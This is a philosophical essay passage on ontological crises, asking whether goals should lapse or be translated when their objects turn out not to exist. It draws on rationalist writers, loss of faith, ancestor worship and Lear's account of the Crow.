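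### The argument for giving up the goal

The argument for letting a goal lapse has not needed a full statement so far, and neither Yudkowsky nor Dai gives one. It might run as follows, where K is the thing the agent wanted:

1. The agent's goal was to have K.
2. Nothing is K, and nothing comes close enough to count as K.
3. So no outcome achieves the goal, or comes closer to achieving it than any other.
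4. The agent owes a substitute, J, a place in its ranking only if J meets a reason the agent already had.
5. So if J meets no such reason, the agent should let the goal lapse without putting J in its place.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Yudkowsky's broader theory of what people ought to want includes a question that helps to test that step. If someone asks you for orange juice, and you know there is none in the refrigerator, should you bring lemonade? You should if your guest is thirsty. If he is halfway through making an orange sauce, the lemonade is no use to him, although it may well be the most similar thing in the refrigerator. Similarity to K is evidence that a substitute would meet the agent's reasons, but it isn't a reason in itself. A translation that gives J a score because J is the nearest match, as de Blanc's map would, in effect gives the agent a new goal.

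Defenders of rescue can accept all this and reply that the reasons behind a goal usually survive. People nearly always want things for some further reason, and that reason rarely involves the discredited theory. The gunner, for example, wanted to breach a wall. Some writers on these crises go further and hold that a person's deepest values hardly ever depend on a world model. On their view, certain patterns in what we see and hear make us feel loved, for instance, and we build models to get more of such feelings. They hold that a new model changes our predictions about where to find these feelings but leaves the feelings as they were.

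That seems true of some goals and false of others. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argued that people value the things they infer, not their own estimates of those things. He wants other people to be happy, not just to look happy to him. Suppose a widow talks every evening to her husband's spirit and feels loved. If she stopped believing in spirits and a friend offered her a drug that produced the same feeling, she might well refuse it. She wanted her husband to love her, and the feeling was her evidence that he did.

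Another objection is that the fourth step would discard values that people reached by mistake and are glad to have. Yudkowsky notes that the Christian belief that God created all human souls equal seems to have helped bring about the movement against slavery. If an abolitionist lost her faith, her opposition to slavery would lapse if equal souls had been her only reason. But an abolitionist in 1800 had usually also heard how people were treated on slave ships. Before losing her faith, she might also have come to want people to be free for its own sake, and that desire would itself be a reason to oppose slavery, even if a false belief first led her to it. The fourth step therefore looks defensible as long as it depends on the reasons the agent has now and not on how the agent acquired them.

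Yudkowsky is undecided about how much of a person's moral theory to keep when the facts change. One could keep every theory that doesn't have to stretch too far to fit the new facts, keep only those that careful reasoning produced, or start again from bare feelings. He argues that most people's explicit theories are incoherent, evil or both, which is a reason to start again. But "all sapient beings should have rights" is also an explicit theory that no one is born believing, so starting again could discard it too.

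### Whether any principled translation exists

Dai raised the more pessimistic possibility that goals stated in terms of our everyday model of the world have no principled translation, because evolution put that model together piecemeal. Many people dislike arbitrariness in morals, so they would not accept a translation without some principle behind it. If other approaches to moral philosophy fail too, he wrote, we would be left with legitimate feelings of angst and nihilism. He asked what was wrong with saying that there may be no solution.

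One commenter replied that the problem has too many solutions. A great many translations meet the single requirement that the robot still gathers change in the kind of house it was built for, and the commenter saw no reason why adding requirements should rule them all out.

A count shows why this is plausible. Suppose the robot's new physics includes ten kinds of doubtful object, such as half-melted, bent, foreign and chocolate coins. The robot can classify each kind as change or not, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to extend its old goal. If it must treat half-melted and bent coins alike, 512 remain. Nine independent requirements of this sort would leave two, in which either all ten kinds are change or none are.

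But requirements can also conflict. Another commenter observed that many modern values assume that nobody can divide, copy or merge human minds. Take a democrat who holds that every person should have one vote, that an exact copy of a person is a person, and that nobody should be able to gain votes by copying themselves. These principles never clashed in the old model. Once a woman can have ten copies, the first two principles give the copies ten votes in total, while the third gives them one. No translation satisfies all three, so the democrat has no solution until she gives one up.

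Dai's worry also applies when many translations remain, because he was asking for a principle that would pick one out. The commenter who thought there were too many solutions joked that it would be a tragic step to insist that the right translation be the only possible one. An agent that insisted on this would treat two good translations as if it had none. That is too strict for coins, just as it would be too strict to stay at the office because two routes home were equally good, but it is less obviously too strict for pain. If two translations of "pain" differ over whether fish feel it, and nothing favours either, an arbitrary choice decides what happens to a great many fish.

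One participant thought that most such ties would disappear if people looked harder. When a concept has several possible translations, they should ask why they care about it, and keep asking until they reach something with a single natural translation. They could break any remaining ties by appealing to their other values or to elegance. Dai answered that this works only if human moral reasoning approximates some well-behaved ideal. People might reach different conclusions depending on the order in which they hear the arguments, and several ideals might be equally close to how they actually reason. The method is still sensible, because it is roughly what the fourth step of the argument for giving up requires, and an agent that tries it and fails loses only some time.

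The reply that there are too many solutions helps much less with things that do not exist. The robot had gathered real coins, so a translation of its goal has past successes to match. The collector never had a flask of phlogiston, so he has no past success from which to work out what a translation should preserve.

### Pleasing the ancestors

Wentworth's post led to a discussion about people who want ghosts to be happy. One participant saw no crisis in this. The participant wanted ghosts to be happy if they exist, and someone who did not believe in ghosts could want the same. A wish of that form already covers a world without ghosts, where nothing has to be done to fulfil it.

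Abram Demski made the case harder. He imagined people whose beliefs justify almost everything they do as a way of making their ancestors happy, and who then learn that the ancestors are not around to be happy or sad. He thought a real person might be tempted by any of four responses:

- Give up whatever ancestor worship had justified, and pursue only the few values that had some other basis.
- Value all the same things, but no longer on account of the ancestors.
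- Value all the same things for the ancestors' sake, but in a more abstract sense that does not require them to be around.
- Value mostly the same things, and change those where ancestor worship had distorted one's view of what is valuable.

Suppose a farmer does three things to please the spirits (the details are not Demski's). She gives a feast for her cousins every autumn, lets a neighbour use her well because her grandfather promised it, and leaves her best field unsown.

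| Response | Feast | Well | Best field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up what the ancestors justified | Stop | Close it | Sow |
| Keep everything, without the ancestors | Continue | Keep it open | Leave unsown |
| Keep everything, in an abstract sense for the ancestors | Continue | Keep it open | Leave unsown |
| Keep most things | Continue | Keep it open | Sow |

The two middle responses give the same result for all three practices, but new information could make their results differ. If the farmer found a letter in which her grandfather said he had always hated the feast, she would have a reason to cancel it under the third response but not under the second.

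The argument for giving up a goal supports the top row of the table only for someone who had no other reasons. The farmer is fond of her cousins, and her neighbour needs the water and has relied on the promise. Her grandfather really did make that promise, so a wish to keep his word carries over intact, even though there is no spirit to be pleased about it today. The field seems to be different, since she left it unsown only for the spirits. Even so, she should find out whether the rest does the soil good before she ploughs it, because a practice can serve a purpose that nobody who follows it has ever stated.

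Checking each practice in this way will probably lead her to the bottom row, as would Yudkowsky's advice to rewind. The two sides differ mainly about what to do when she can't tell whether a reason survives. She might go on talking to her grandfather at his grave, for example, without knowing whether it comforts her or is just a habit. A defender of rescue would tell her to continue unless she finds that the old belief was distorting her judgement, while a defender of lapse would tell her to stop unless she finds a reason to go on. The choice hardly matters when the practice is so small a burden, but it would matter a good deal if she had to give the spirits an ox every spring.

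The participants were interested in what an AI system should do for people like her. One suggestion was that it should learn how people think, on reflection, they ought to handle the discovery that something they valued is not part of the real world. This may differ from how they actually handle it. People have plenty of experience to draw on, because they make such discoveries all the time.

### Losing faith

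The most common discovery of this kind in modern times is probably that there is no God, but writers on ontological crises disagree about whether it counts as one. The glossary on LessWrong, the discussion site where Dai posted, gives loss of faith as a clear example, because a believer's goals come from a very specific view of life and may become obsolete or even nonsensical without it, so the person has to reconstruct their preferences. Dai thought it was hardly a crisis, since only the number of gods changes.

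One critic answered Dai with the example of a believer who ranks outcomes first by how far they please God, and considers anything else only to break ties. If God drops out of the believer's world model, the tie-breakers decide everything. Dai replied that such a believer would not change at all, because nobody who reasons with probabilities can go from believing in God to giving God's existence a probability of exactly zero, and while any chance remains, pleasing God still comes first. This believer would act for the sake of a world that almost certainly isn't real, much as AIXI-atomic does.

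Dai doubted that anybody is like this, because religious people quite often do what they believe God has forbidden. A more realistic believer weighs God's pleasure against other things. Suppose that going to church is worth 100 to her if God exists and nothing otherwise, and that it costs her a fishing trip worth 3. If p is her probability that God exists, she should go to church as long as

100p > 3,

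which means until p falls below 0.03. Her habits would change one at a time as her doubts grew, beginning with the ones that cost her most for the least expected good. Nothing in her utility function ever becomes undefined.

The critic had a second believer in mind, whose whole morality follows from the premise that we ought to do what God wants. Without God, this person has no premises left. The critic suggested that they could still do what God would want if God existed, which is no more incoherent than taking any other fictional character as a model. Yudkowsky considered nearly the same believer, but would rather go back to the feelings that first made the idea of God attractive and work out what they imply in a world without God. Dai thought that people who profess such a morality have other values all along, and fall back on them when that morality fails.

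Dai seems to be right about most people, who loved their children before they had any theology and still love them afterwards. But the glossary's description fits some believers. Imagine a nun who joined her order to nurse the sick and to grow closer to God. After she loses her faith, she can still rank hospitals by how well they treat their patients, but she can't rank her days by how close they brought her to God, because she no longer believes that any day brought her closer than another. Her goal of nursing the sick has survived intact, while her goal of growing closer to God has lapsed. Whether she would call this a crisis probably depends on which goal was more important to her.

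Unbelievers, too, can be slow to give up such a goal. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Long-awaited God post*, recalls turning down Friday-night invitations to Hillel, a Jewish student organisation, because he was an atheist. One Friday he realised that if God did not exist, God did not care where he went that evening. No atheist deity was judging him either, so he should go only if he wanted to. He went, found that the unbelievers greatly outnumbered the believers, and stopped going after a year or two, partly out of boredom. Until that Friday he had acted much as if a deity would be displeased with him for going, though he believed in none.

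*Atheism = Untheism + Antitheism* describes the ideal end of this process as a society in which people who hear the question "What's left, when God is gone?" look puzzled and ask what exactly is missing. This resembles Yudkowsky's test of imagining what you would think if you had always known the truth, and it shows a limit of that test. Someone who grew up without religion would not miss God, but the former nun may still have reason to. She can accept that nobody was ever listening, stop arranging her life around prayer, and still wish that somebody had been. A goal can leave regret even after it stops guiding any choice, and that regret is not a factual mistake.

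### The Crow after the buffalo

Yudkowsky wondered whether one might choose between versions of a person's values by showing somebody the results and seeing whether they recoil. As a counterargument, he said the ancient Greeks might have recoiled at how little later people would think of a glorious death in battle. A people much closer to our own time lost a similar ideal within a generation, without finding any of their beliefs about it false.

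*Radical Hope* (2006), by the philosopher Jonathan Lear, tells the story of the Crow, who hunted buffalo on the northern plains and fought neighbouring tribes, above all the Sioux. A warrior won honour by counting coups, acts of bravery such as striking an armed enemy with a stick before doing him any harm. A man who planted his coup-stick in the ground during a battle marked a line from which he would not retreat. By the mid-1880s the Crow were living on a reservation, the buffalo were gone, and the United States government had stopped the tribes from fighting each other. The Crow chief, Plenty Coups, later told his life story to the writer Frank Linderman but would not talk about the years on the reservation, saying, "After this nothing happened."

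Lear asks what it would take for that remark to be true. He compares two ways you might be unable to order buffalo at a restaurant. The kitchen may have run out, or restaurants may no longer exist, so that nothing you could say would count as ordering. Lear thinks the Crow were in the second situation. A man on the reservation could still push a stick into the ground, but without a battle it did not mark a line he would die to defend.

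In terms of world models, which Lear does not use, this differs from the refutation of a theory. The Crow had been right about coups. Plenty Coups really had counted many of them, and he did not have to conclude in old age that he had never counted any, whereas the collector has to conclude that nobody ever owned any phlogiston. A Crow's model of the world in 1890 still contained coups, in the past, and his utility function could still give them a high score. His trouble was that for every action a open to him,

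P(coup | a) = 0.

So the goal had not strictly lapsed, because it still ranked outcomes that he recognised, but it no longer helped him choose what to do. Lear would probably say that this understates the loss. In his view, the Crow had lost the terms in which they made sense of their lives, and a historian who can define "coup" correctly does not restore those terms. That is a fair point, but the Crow were still better placed than the collector in one respect, because they had real examples of what they valued and could ask what had been good about them.

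Lear mainly asks whether courage could survive when the acts that had defined it were no longer possible. As a boy, Plenty Coups dreamed that the buffalo disappeared and strange spotted animals replaced them. A storm then blew down every tree in a forest except the one where the chickadee lived, a bird the Crow admired for listening and learning from others. The elders took this to mean that white people would take over the country, and that the Crow could survive this if they learned from others as the chickadee does. Plenty Coups followed this advice as chief. He kept the peace with the United States, went to Washington to defend Crow land, and urged young people to go to school.

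Lear argues that this took courage, even without a coup-stick, because Plenty Coups ran serious risks for something worth having. Lear calls Plenty Coups's attitude radical hope. Plenty Coups committed himself to the idea that the Crow could live well again before anyone had the concepts to say what living well would be.

This isn't quite rewinding, since a Crow warrior had learned what courage was by fighting and had no earlier idea of it to go back to. Plenty Coups kept a place for a goal he could not yet state, rather than swapping one definite goal for another. An agent with a utility function could do something similar by giving weight to keeping its options open, but somebody would have to choose that weight, which could not be worked out from the agent's old scores. A warrior of 1850 might also have thought that a chief who sent boys to school was surrendering. Lear's reading depends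 on a thinner idea of courage than that warrior had, and the warrior would have been entitled to ask who had changed it.

The Crow made a similar decision about their Sun Dance, a ceremony in which they had asked for help in taking revenge on an enemy. Lear writes that once there were no more wars to fight, they could keep dancing although the dance had lost its point, find a new purpose for it, or stop. They stopped in about 1875. In 1941 they took up a Sun Dance they had learned from the Shoshone, in which they prayed mainly for health.
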